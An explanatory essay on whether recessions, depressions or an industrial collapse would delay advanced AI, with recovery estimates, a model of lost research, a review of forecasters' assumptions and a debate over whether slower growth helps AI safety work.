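Many companies seem to replace workers with machines during recessions. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu tracked the share of Americans employed in jobs vulnerable to earlier waves of automation, such as clerical and factory work. Planet Money reports that 88 per cent of the decline in that share between 1990 and 2017 happened during recessions or in the months just before and after them. There were three recessions in that period, and they cover less than a third of it even with a full year added before and after each.

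This pattern doesn't prove that recessions caused the automation. Factories often lay people off in recessions whether or not they have new machines, and the jobs may not return because production has moved abroad. Comparing cities offers better evidence. The economists Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn studied online job advertisements from American cities before and after the recession of 2008. In the hardest-hit cities, employers raised their requirements for education and computer skills more than employers elsewhere, and the difference lasted for years. Companies that raised their requirements also tended to invest more in computers.

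Evidence from other countries gives less support to the idea that recessions make companies automate. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 rich countries between 1970 and 2011. They did not find that employment had recently recovered more slowly in industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots. The American pattern may therefore depend on something particular to American companies, such as how easily they can dismiss workers.

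Even if a recession made companies use more AI, that wouldn't directly improve the best AI systems. If an insurance company replaces its claims clerks with an existing model, someone still has to pay for the research behind the next one. Serving the extra customers would also take up chips that developers could have used for research.

Wider use of AI could help indirectly by bringing in revenue, but competition might prevent much of that gain. If companies used three times as much AI and the price fell by two-thirds, developers would earn no more than before. Planet Money points out that such a price war could ruin AI investors and also make it cheaper to replace workers. To meet its computing commitments without new investors, OpenAI would need its revenue to average about $155 billion a year until the end of the decade, three times what it was in November. This assumes that it also used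 all $130 billion from its balance sheet and had no other costs.

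## Could a society that lost its industry get back to advanced AI?

A society that lost its industry could probably get back to advanced AI if enough people survived and kept some idea of how science works, but it would more likely take centuries than decades. The evidence is thin, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe* notes that research on global catastrophes neglects what happens to the survivors. Existing estimates rely on how industry first arose and on guesses about what people would do differently the second time.

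*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who thinks the loss would be permanent has to explain why people would keep failing to rebuild. They would not need to recreate today's institutions and technologies. Advanced AI would require a great deal of computing power, but not necessarily oil or anything like today's companies.

### What would the survivors start with?

In the mildest case, the world loses electricity while most people are still alive. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* considers solar storms, cyberattacks and high-altitude nuclear explosions, which can disable power grids over a wide area. Engineers, libraries and most machines would survive. If people got the power stations running again within a few years, the delay might last decades.

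People rebuilding industry would need to eat in the meantime, and modern farms need fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. If engineers had to leave the cities to look for food, they couldn't repair electrical transformers. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* estimates how far crop yields would fall after a global loss of infrastructure. It assumes that people could still make and distribute hand tools and animal-drawn tools. According to the paper, the losses would be greater without them.

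In a much worse case, 99% of people die, leaving about 80 million. In the worst case short of extinction, the survivors' descendants forget how to farm and live by hunting and gathering.

Survivors would still inherit a lot of useful material. Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, told 80,000 Hours that the metal in a collapsed skyscraper would still be worth smelting a thousand years later, however badly it had corroded. The world has roughly four tonnes of steel in use per person, so if one person in a hundred survived, each would inherit about 400 tonnes. Old tools would also save time. Engineers took two or three centuries to perfect the precision screw, but anyone who finds a good one can use it to cut more.

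Several regions could try to rebuild separately. *No Place to Hide?* argues that places with a larger industrial base are better protected, partly because they could make replacement parts when trade stopped. Suppose that five regions each have a 30 per cent chance of rebuilding industry within 500 years. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent, and the others could then copy it. But if the same problem, such as a lack of fuel, could stop all of them, the chance that any succeeds may be little higher than 30 per cent.

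### How long might recovery take?

Adding up how long each stage took in the past gives a simple estimate of the wait. People in the Near East needed about 2,000 years to get from their first attempts at farming to established agriculture. In 23 regional histories, going from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society typically took about 2,500 years. Reaching a modern economy took about another 500. The total is 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

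Rebuilding industry would probably take less time than developing it did originally, when people had to invent everything along the way. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 per cent to 25 per cent in only 50 years, because it could adopt what other countries had already developed. Survivors would have no foreign experts to ask, but they could learn from books and ruins.

A more elaborate estimate comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It assumes that farming would return quickly, because people took it up independently in several regions after the climate stabilized about 11,700 years ago. Industry is harder to predict because it arose only once. The estimate uses an average wait for industry of 10,000 years if Britain industrialized when one should have expected it to, and 90,000 years if Britain was very lucky. It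 then divides the wait by the product of five factors, each representing how many times faster recovery would be the second time.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Fuels, minerals and leftover goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 | 1 |

The low figures multiply to about 2.7 and the high ones to 90. Recovery would therefore take between 100 and 3,700 years, or between 1,000 and 33,000 if Britain was lucky.

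Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the habit of testing ideas by experiment. If they didn't survive, the first range would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. The researcher who made the estimate calls this factor very speculative. Since making the estimate, she has become more worried about permanent stagnation, mainly because extreme global warming might make farming difficult for a very long time.

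Other effective altruists think even her lower range is too pessimistic. One guesses that hunter-gatherers would need at most about a century to reach the level of ancient Athens, and that a society like Athens, with old machines and diagrams to study, could industrialise in another century. On this view, earlier societies were slow because they had to come up with each invention themselves and because their rulers preferred to spend money on monuments, but a ruler who knew that research could produce cannons in 50 years and bombers in 100 would fund it.

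The same person admits that the hard part is Athens's culture of discovery, which most ancient cities lacked, but expects survivors to remember enough of the old world to make up for lacking it. I doubt that remembering science is enough. A ruler who wants guns might pay blacksmiths to copy old ones without ever funding an experiment. China under the Song dynasty had printing, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, yet its industrial growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Unlike the survivors, though, nobody in Song China knew that an industrial society was possible. Two hundred years seems plausible for a region that kept its schools open, but optimistic for one that had gone back to hunting.

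After rebuilding its industry, a society would still need time to develop advanced AI. About 75 years passed between the first transistor and ChatGPT. Survivors could shorten that period if they still had today's research papers, because they would already know which algorithms work. If better algorithms cut the compute needed a thousandfold, survivors could use chips about twenty years less advanced, at the usual pace of Moore's law.

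### Could they manage without cheap coal and oil?

People have already extracted most of the easily reached oil and much of the easily reached coal. Britain's first steam engines wasted most of their fuel and were worth running mainly at coal mines, where they pumped out water and fuel cost almost nothing. Without such cheap fuel, survivors might see no reason to build the first inefficient engines.

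However, there is plenty of coal left. Dartnell says that China and Russia still have a lot of it close to the surface. The world's proven reserves come to about a trillion tonnes, although that counts what modern companies can mine, and people with picks and shovels could get at much less. If they could reach only 1 per cent, it would last them more than 600 years at the rate Britain mined coal in 1800, about 15 million tonnes a year. (The world now burns almost nine billion tonnes a year, so a collapse in 2100 would leave them much less.)

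Heat is the hardest thing to get without coal. In an essay quoted in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell explains that mirrors can concentrate sunlight to make steam, but can't easily produce the temperatures inside a blast furnace. Industry would therefore have to burn another fuel, and charcoal works well. Brazilian companies still use it to make millions of tonnes of iron a year.

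Making iron with charcoal takes a lot of land. If a tonne of iron needs 2.5 tonnes of dry wood, and a hectare of managed forest grows five tonnes a year, each hectare supports two tonnes of iron a year. Matching today's steel output of about 1.9 billion tonnes a year would then take almost a quarter of the world's forests. But a society of 80 million people could make as much per person with a forest about the size of Portugal, and it would need less while it still had scrap to melt.

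Rivers and wind could supply the electricity. During the Bosnian war, civilians built floating generators out of car alternators. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got over 50,000 kilowatt hours a year from it, a little more than half the total energy used per American. Electric furnaces can melt scrap, and manufacturers already use them to make silicon from quartz, with charcoal or wood chips among the ingredients.

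Dartnell thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult but might be possible. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at about 95 per cent with accessible coal and 90 per cent without. These are only guesses, but they suggest coal would affect the speed of recovery more than whether it happens. The main risk is that expensive energy would make output grow more slowly than the population. If output grew by 0.5 per cent a year and the population by 1 per cent, people would get poorer every year and have less to spare for research.

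### Could people relearn the skills from books?

Much of what scientists have written down would survive. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Roughly 700,000 are in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies, and about 80,000 are in countries with very dry regions, where books could last for centuries.

But library books would be a poor guide to rebuilding industry because, as Dartnell complains, they tend to explain how people do things now rather than the intermediate steps survivors would need. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) also distinguishes knowing facts from having a skill, as recognising a bicycle differs from being able to ride one. Chipmaking depends on such skills, as TSMC's trouble staffing its Arizona fab showed, and nobody would have them a few generations after a collapse.

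People have lost skills even when they could still see good examples of the work. Europeans went for many centuries without building in concrete as the Romans had, although the Pantheon was still standing. The people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers. A craft survives only if a few pupils turn out better, and a small group may not have any.

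Survivors could start with much easier skills than those of 2026. Dartnell made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells, chalk and soda ash, and he thinks the Romans could have built a microscope if someone had told them how. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Engineers in the 1960s cut the patterns for some of their chips by hand. Losing today's methods would set chipmaking back to roughly that stage, and people could then advance again with a fair idea of what they were working towards.

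### How many people does a chip industry need?

A population of 80 million might be too small to make advanced chips. If half of them work and 80 per cent of the workers farm, as in many pre-industrial societies, only 8 million people are left to do everything else. If farmers remember enough agricultural science to feed five other people each, about 27 million are left. Suppose advanced chipmaking needs two million workers, including its suppliers and the people who train its engineers. That is a quarter of the non-farm workers in the first case and about 7 per cent in the second, which is still a very large share for one industry.

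The population could grow, however. The United States had only about 200 million people when Intel released the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, although it also traded with Europe and Japan. At 1 per cent a year, 80 million people would become 200 million in 92 years and a billion in about 250. The growing population would also need ships and railways, because scattered settlements can't share specialists without them. A small population is therefore a reason to expect a delay of a century or more, but not a permanent one.

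### Would the second attempt collapse too?

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter's theory of collapse, summarised in an essay named after his 1988 book *The collapse of complex societies*, might apply to any society complex enough to make chips. In his account, societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, armies and specialists. Each addition takes more resources and achieves less than the one before. Eventually a society uses so many resources to maintain what it has that it can't survive a war or drought it once could have.

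Tainter thinks the next collapse will be global, since any country that simplified its economy to avoid one would risk domination by its rivals. Recovery would then be harder than in the past, because no intact neighbour would be left to preserve the lost society's knowledge. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* argues that many famous collapses were local and partly reorganisations. When the Khmer capital Angkor declined, for instance, Thai kingdoms took over some of its architectural knowledge.

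But Tainter's theory allows for recovery. If complexity has diminishing returns, a very simple society should gain the most from a little more of it, such as a first school or a decent road, so the survivors would have good reason to rebuild. Chipmaking might still be out of reach, because it is one of the most complex things people do, and a society with more expensive energy might reach the point of diminishing returns first. Tainter thought that even the present society needs a more abundant source of energy to put off collapse. He couldn't tell whether it had already reached diminishing returns, so his theory gives no way to predict where a second society would stop.

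The economist Wim Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, gives a more direct reason to doubt that industry would return. He borrows a model from evolutionary biology in which an outcome requires k improbable steps, each of which would usually take much longer than the time available. The chance of completing them all within time t is then roughly

P(t) ∝ t^k

Naudé argues that the Industrial Revolution needed at least six such steps, including a large enough population, sufficient skills and a shift to smaller, better-educated families. Survivors who had to repeat all six would need a lot of luck, and halving the time available would cut their chance of success 64-fold. If they kept the results of four, halving the time would cut it only fourfold.

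The number of steps is uncertain, since Naudé bases it on his reading of the literature about the causes of the Industrial Revolution. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, but this is weak evidence that it was improbable. Other countries could copy Britain once it had industrialised, so we can't know which of them would have industrialised on their own.

Naudé also predicts that economic growth will end in less than 400 years because of thermodynamic limits, or about 26 years after someone invents artificial superintelligence. The 400-year limit would not prevent a Singularity in the next century or two, and the 26-year limit applies only once superintelligence exists. A collapse might even postpone the thermodynamic limit, because a smaller economy gives off less waste heat.

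### What would turn a delay into prevention?

Repeated collapses could prevent advanced AI even if people recovered from every one. Blanco and her colleagues simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In their model, a society uses up its resources while its technology improves by a fixed amount each year. When the resources run out or a random disaster strikes, the society loses part of its technology and stays dormant for a time. It then gets back a fraction of its original resources and starts again.

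If we leave out random disasters, their equations imply a limit on how far such a society can get in the long run:

highest level = yearly progress × active years per cycle / share of technology lost in each collapse

In one scenario, "Living with the Land", the society is active for 240 years before its first collapse. After that, it has only enough resources for 24 years of activity between dormant periods of 100 years. Its technology grows by 0.006 a year, on a scale where the starting level is 1, and falls by 80 per cent in each collapse. The formula gives a limit of 0.18, so in the long run the society never gets back to a fifth of its starting level. In another scenario, "Ouroboros", the society is active for about 215 years at a time and loses 40 per cent of its technology in each collapse. Its technology grows more slowly, by 0.0015 a year, but the limit is much higher, at about 0.81.

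Blanco and colleagues find that the rate at which a society uses up its resources, and the fraction it gets back after a collapse, usually have the greatest effect on how much of the time it is active. They acknowledge that these results depend on invented numbers. They assume dormant periods of up to 100 years, so the model can't be used to estimate how long recovery would take. Progress in the model is also equally slow every time, though people who can read about an invention should reach it sooner than those who had to think of it. On the other hand, the model restores the same fraction of resources after every collapse, which is too optimistic for coal.

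A single collapse would be much less likely to prevent advanced AI, however long the recovery took. The length of time humans and their close relatives have existed suggests that the chance of a natural disaster wiping out humanity is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, people would have about a 96 per cent chance of surviving natural disasters through a 33,000-year recovery. Such a long delay would still be compatible with Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless their efforts effectively cease.

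Those efforts would end permanently only if whatever stopped them also lasted. A climate too hot or unstable for farming might be enough, since temperatures could stay high for hundreds of thousands of years. Survivors might also blame technology for the disaster and decide to live without it, but every group and its descendants would have to agree. Any group that changed its mind could make better weapons than its neighbours. Preventing this would take surveillance and force on every continent, which would be very hard without advanced technology.

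## How much would each kind of collapse change the expected date?

If research lost half its budget for ten years and then fully recovered, a Singularity due in thirty years might arrive less than a year late. A smaller but permanent loss could delay it by several years, and a lasting slowdown in the growth of research could delay it by more than ten.

These figures come from a simple model. Suppose that the Singularity needs a fixed total of research, and that the world's yearly research grows continuously at 7 per cent, doubling about every ten years. If one unit is a year of research at today's rate, the total after T years is

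total = (e^(0.07·T) − 1) / 0.07

After thirty years the total is about 102 units, so a Singularity that needs 102 units arrives in year 30.

If a slump halves research from the start and research jumps back to its old trend after ten years, about 7.2 of the 14.5 units normally produced in that decade are lost. By year 30, however, the world produces 8.2 units a year and the rate is still rising, so making up the loss delays the Singularity by only about 0.9 years.

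A commenter on LessWrong estimated a delay of 1.75 years for this case, without showing the calculation. That is about twice the right answer for a Singularity due in thirty years, but nearly right for one due in twenty, because the world would then be doing only about four units of research a year and would need longer to replace the lost 7.2. The commenter also expected the neglected field to attract extra money after the slump, because it would offer the easiest discoveries. If this raised research to 25 per cent above trend throughout the second decade, there would be no delay.

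### Why the shape of the loss matters more than its depth

The table compares five ways of losing research, all starting now.

| What happens to research | Shortfall after one year | Shortfall in year 30 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for five years, then returns to trend | 100% | none | 0.7 years |
| Halves for ten years, then returns to trend | 50% | none | 0.9 years |
| Falls by a quarter for good, then grows at 7% | 25% | 25% | 3.7 years |
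| Falls by half for good, then grows at 7% | 50% | 50% | 9.0 years |
| Grows at 3.5% a year instead of 7% | 3% | 65% | 13.5 years |

Five years without any research would delay the expected date by about eight months, while permanently losing a quarter of research would delay it by five times as much. The worst case, growth at 3.5 per cent, hardly looks like a collapse in its early years. Research is only 16 per cent below trend after five years, but the gap keeps widening.

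This is because most of the research happens late. Without a slump, the world does 57 per cent of the 102 units in the last ten years and only 14 per cent in the first ten. The delay therefore depends mainly on how far below trend research still is in the final decade, and the depth of the slump at its worst is a poor guide to that.

At 7 per cent growth, research needs 4.1 years to regain the quarter it lost. It then follows the path it would have followed without the collapse, but 4.1 years later. The world also does about 3.6 units of research during those 4.1 years, which saves a little over five months at the end and leaves a delay of 3.7 years.

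The timing of a slump matters too. If research halves for ten years and then returns to trend, the delay depends on when the slump begins:

| Slump begins in | Delay |
|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0.9 years |
| Year 10 | 1.7 years |
| Year 20 | 3.2 years |
| Year 25 | 3.7 years |
| Year 28 | 1.8 years |

A late slump delays the Singularity more than an earlier one because it falls in the years when the world does the most research. A very late slump delays it less because little work remains.

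An AI investment crash would probably reduce research only temporarily, if investors eventually came back. A depression is more likely to reduce it permanently, since output usually doesn't return to its old trend. If a banking crisis permanently lowered research by 10 per cent, in line with the typical lasting loss of output, the delay would be about 1.3 years. That is modest for a serious crisis, but the delay would increase quickly if the crisis also reduced growth.

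Most of the delay from an industrial collapse would come from the interruption in research. If research stopped now for 100 years and restarted at a tenth of today's level, with nothing forgotten, the wait after the restart would be about 61 years instead of 30. The total delay would then be about 131 years. It would be longer if the survivors had to relearn much of what people know today.

The results also depend on how fast research would have grown without the collapse. In each row of the next table, the Singularity would otherwise have come in year 30.

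| Normal growth of research | Half for ten years, then back to trend | Permanent loss of a quarter | Growth halves for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 2.9 years | 7.0 years | 4.4 years |
| 7% a year | 0.9 years | 3.7 years | 13.5 years |
| 20% a year | 2 weeks | 1.4 years | 23 years |

A field that grows very fast can make up for lost budgets almost at once, but a slowdown in its growth sets it back badly. AI looks more like the bottom row than the middle one, since developers' compute has grown much faster than 20 per cent a year. Consistent with this, Whitfill and colleagues found that slower growth in compute could delay long time horizons by years. But AI could not keep growing that fast for thirty years anyway, so the bottom row overstates the effect of a slowdown.

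The model's weakest assumption is that the Singularity requires a fixed total amount of research. If each discovery has to wait for the one before it, research done in 2050 may not make up for research missed in 2030. A slump would then cause a longer delay than the model predicts, because ten times the money would not produce the missing discoveries ten times as fast. If the Singularity instead depends on how much research the world is doing at the time, a slump followed by full recovery would cause no delay.

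### The chance that a collapse comes first

A collapse can delay the Singularity only if it happens beforehand, so the length of the wait matters. If the chance of a collapse is h in each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

chance = 1 − (1 − h)^n

If the chance of an economic collapse is 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent over five years and 55 per cent over forty. Someone who expects the Singularity within five years could therefore mostly ignore the risk, but a collapse would be more likely than not before a Singularity forty years away.

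Few forecasters put numbers on this risk, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) do in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. They count one depression in about 200 years that slowed technology, the Great Depression, which gives a chance of 0.5 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over twenty years. They assume that half of such depressions would not delay transformative AGI past 2043, perhaps because AI would already be too far along. That leaves a 5 per cent chance that a depression delays it past 2043.

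As evidence that the Great Depression slowed technology, they cite US patent applications, which fell by more than 40 per cent and did not regain their old peak until the 1960s. They admit that inventors still produced a great deal in the 1930s. Companies also hired many more researchers then, so the patent figures probably overstate the damage.

One depression in 200 years is very little evidence for estimating how often they happen. If depressions occur at random, the record is consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any rate from 0.013 to 2.8 per cent a year. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one would be between 0.25 and 43 per cent. The annual range includes both the 2 per cent used above and a rate forty times lower.

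Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worry much more about war. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40 per cent, mostly because China might invade Taiwan, and the chance that such a war would push transformative AGI past their deadline at 75 per cent. They give pandemics a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Multiplying the chances of avoiding all three disasters gives

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.60

So they think there is about a 40 per cent chance that war, disease or depression causes a delay past 2043. These categories overlap. A war over Taiwan could both destroy chip factories and cause a depression, and they fear a pandemic partly because it might cause one too. Their 5 per cent presumably covers only depressions with other causes, so the total risk of delay from economic collapse must be higher.

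They also estimate a 2 per cent chance that a depression stops transformative AGI from arriving by 2100, compared with 5 per cent for 2043. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of a depression between 2023 and 2100 is about 32 per cent, but most depressions would leave decades for research to recover before the later deadline. A depression that delayed AI by seven years might make it miss the 2043 deadline but still arrive before 2100.

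Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recommend much lower estimates of all these risks for anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years. That is sensible because a shorter wait reduces the exposure. But the yearly risk may also rise as AI improves, so the reduction may be smaller than the formula implies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a country might attack a rival that seems about to build transformative AGI. An AI investment crash is also more likely after several years of very rapid spending than in an average year.

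### Two meanings of "expected date"

In statistics, the expected date is the mean, the average of all possible dates weighted by how likely they are. Forecasters more often report the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A small chance of a very long delay can make the mean much later while barely changing the median.

If, without a collapse, the Singularity is equally likely to come at any time between 2030 and 2060, the mean and median dates are both 2045. Adding a 5 per cent chance of a collapse that delays it by a century moves the mean to 2050, but moves the median by less than ten months. If the delay were a thousand years, the mean would be 2095, and the median would be the same as with a century's delay.

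The median date stays about the same only while collapse is unlikely. If the chance of collapse rose to 55 per cent, as it would over forty years at 2 per cent a year, the median would jump to about 2133. Two people who disagreed only about whether the chance is 45 or 55 per cent could therefore publish median dates many decades apart.

The three kinds of collapse also contribute very different amounts to the mean. The chances and delays in this table are invented, and the calculation is simplified so that at most one of the events happens.

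| Event | Chance before the Singularity | Delay if it happens | Added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment crash | 40% | 1 year | 0.4 years |
| Depression | 5% | 4 years | 0.2 years |
| Industrial collapse | 1% | 300 years | 3 years |

Together, the collapses move the mean date by 3.6 years, and most of that comes from industrial collapse, the least likely of them. They move the median by about nine months. If the chance of an industrial collapse were 0.1 per cent, it would add less to the mean than the investment crash. At 5 per cent, it would add fifteen years. Nobody can estimate this chance well enough to choose between such figures, so a precise mean date would be of very little use.

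If some collapses would prevent the Singularity forever, its date has no finite mean. The date still has a median as long as the Singularity will more likely than not happen eventually. For most purposes, it is more useful to give the median and state the chance of a very long delay separately.

### What forecasters assume about disruption

Published forecasts differ in whether they include the chance of a collapse, and people often quote them without saying which kind they are.

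The largest survey of AI researchers leaves out severe collapses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 1,714 combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. An industrial collapse would clearly break the assumption. An AI investment crash probably wouldn't, since most science would continue. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a depression would break it.

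The same question had produced a date of 2060 only a year earlier, so the researchers' forecast moved by thirteen years with no change in the assumption about disruption. In the model with 7 per cent growth, only a permanent halving of research growth moves the date as much. Uncertainty about AI itself therefore affects these dates more than the usual kinds of economic crisis do.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, announced in August 2026 that its forecasts would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but some of them had assumed there would be none. The group thinks a forecast without such slowdowns is more informative than one that depends on guesses about how likely each of them is.

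The forecast's example of a slowdown is government intervention, and it doesn't mention a depression. But a depression presumably also falls outside the forecast, because a shortage of money isn't a technical obstacle. Some kinds of economic trouble can still affect the group's model through its assumptions about compute. Brendan, one of the forecasters, notes that these assumptions date from the previous December and that he had since come to expect more investment. If an AI investment crash proved him wrong, he could enter lower compute figures and get a later date.

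The model gave a 70 per cent chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In his own forecast, Brendan lowered these chances to 60 and 80 per cent, partly to allow for unknown problems that would cause delay. Under the group's new assumption, those problems do not include economic collapse.

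For dates as close as the group's, leaving out collapse makes little difference. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. That was a little over two years away. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of a collapse in two years is about 4 per cent, too little to move a median by much. (The Singularity would need further progress after the automated coder, so its exposure is longer.)

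A crash could still matter if it came immediately. The group's simplest method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now doubles their speed, that the automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup, and that the speedup minus one doubles every five months. That quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If a crash made each doubling take ten months, the wait would be three and a half years. The method assumes a constant doubling time, without accounting for how further progress is funded.

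The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) treats a long delay differently, by asking first whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before 2100 and then when. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel gave a median 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert forecast 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

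The questions set no condition about disruption, so panellists could take it into account. A collapse that delayed AGI until 2150 would affect only the first answer, because it would count as a "no" before 2100 and the forecast of the year excludes those cases. A ten-year depression would mostly affect the second answer, by making the date later.

The date that allows for the 20 per cent is the year when the two answers together give a 50 per cent chance. The second forecast must reach 62.5 per cent by then, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between its median, 2050, and its upper quartile, 2065, so the date is about 2057. The calculation is rough because different experts gave the two median answers, but it shows that quoting 2050 alone makes the panel sound more confident than it is.

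Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, also sets no condition about disruption in its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Early in 2025, 1,499 people had answered it, with a combined median of April 2030 and quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. By July 2026 the median had moved to October 2032.

In the 2025 forecast, the upper quartile was eight years after the median, while the lower quartile was only three and a half years before it. A chance of economic collapse would skew the forecast this way, but so would a chance that AI turned out to be harder than expected. Forecasters also gave a 1.7 per cent chance to dates after December 2199. If they had thought carefully about industrial collapse, the chance they gave to one that delays AI for centuries could be at most 1.7 per cent. But they have little reason to think carefully about it,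 since nobody can score that part of the forecast for over 170 years.

### Would a delay help safety research?

A delay in all AI research would not necessarily change what happens when advanced AI arrives, but Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that slower economic growth could help people prepare for it. He thought that building an AI whose goals reliably match people's would take a long series of insights, each depending on the one before, and such work is hard to divide among many people. Building a powerful AI without that guarantee could make better use of large teams and computing power. Faster growth pays for more people and computers, so it would speed up work on powerful AI more than work on safety.

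He wrote that he would prefer powerful AI to arrive in 2055 rather than 2035. He wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should pass up a chance to speed up the world economy. He did not propose trying to slow it, which he thought would be risky and unlikely to achieve much.

The model with 7 per cent growth illustrates when his argument would apply. Suppose that safety research takes 32 years, however much money it gets, and that powerful AI would normally arrive in year 30. If research on powerful AI permanently lost a quarter of its budget, the AI would arrive in year 33.7, after the safety research was finished. A deeper but temporary cut might not delay it enough. If the budget halved for ten years and then recovered, the AI would arrive in year 30.9, still before the safety research was finished.

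The example assumes that safety researchers can keep working throughout the slump. If their work slows by the same proportion as AI research, both finish later and in the same order. Safety researchers who depend on donations might fare worse than researchers building commercial AI. In an industrial collapse, both groups would have to stop, and might resume a century later roughly where they left off.

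Katja Grace, who later led the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, replied that growth would help most with work that is hard to divide, the opposite of what Yudkowsky had argued. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence work that several would otherwise have had to share. A robotic car, for example, gives a researcher extra hours to think. Yudkowsky had described growth as speeding up time, but Grace thought it was more like slowing time down, since people could do more before any given date.

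Grace's reply works if growth makes each researcher more productive while the number of researchers stays about the same. But AI developers have grown by hiring more people and, above all, buying far more computing power, which fits Yudkowsky's account better. However, AI assistants also let each researcher do more, including safety researchers, so Grace's point has become stronger since she made it.

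Others attacked different steps of the argument. One commenter thought that extra money would do little for chip research, which already had plenty, but a great deal for safety research, which had very little. Growth would then favour safety. Another thought Yudkowsky's position relied on so many separate claims that the chance of all of them being true was below 1 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that one can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough supposedly necessary steps, even a moon landing. (The same suspicion applies to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who multiply ten probabilities to get a 0.4 per cent chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They reply that the method gives 41 per cent for 2100, so it doesn't always produce a tiny number.)

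A poorer world might also take more risks. Voters whose incomes have stagnated may support any technology they think will bring growth, and governments may be less willing to cooperate or to pay for research on its risks. But slower economic change may also give people more time to adapt their institutions. Both effects are hard to measure, and either could matter more than a delay of two or three years.

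The strongest objection is that economic growth is a poor guide to AI funding. Research is such a small part of the economy that it can expand while everything else shrinks. Suppose a country spends 1 per cent of its output on research. If a cold war cuts output by 10 per cent but doubles that share, research spending rises by 80 per cent. A commenter made this point in 2013 with the United States and China in mind, and said that governments usually spend far more on research than companies do. That is no longer true of AI, but a government that feared losing a war could still add to what companies spend, and it would probably want results quickly. An economic slump could then bring powerful AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe.
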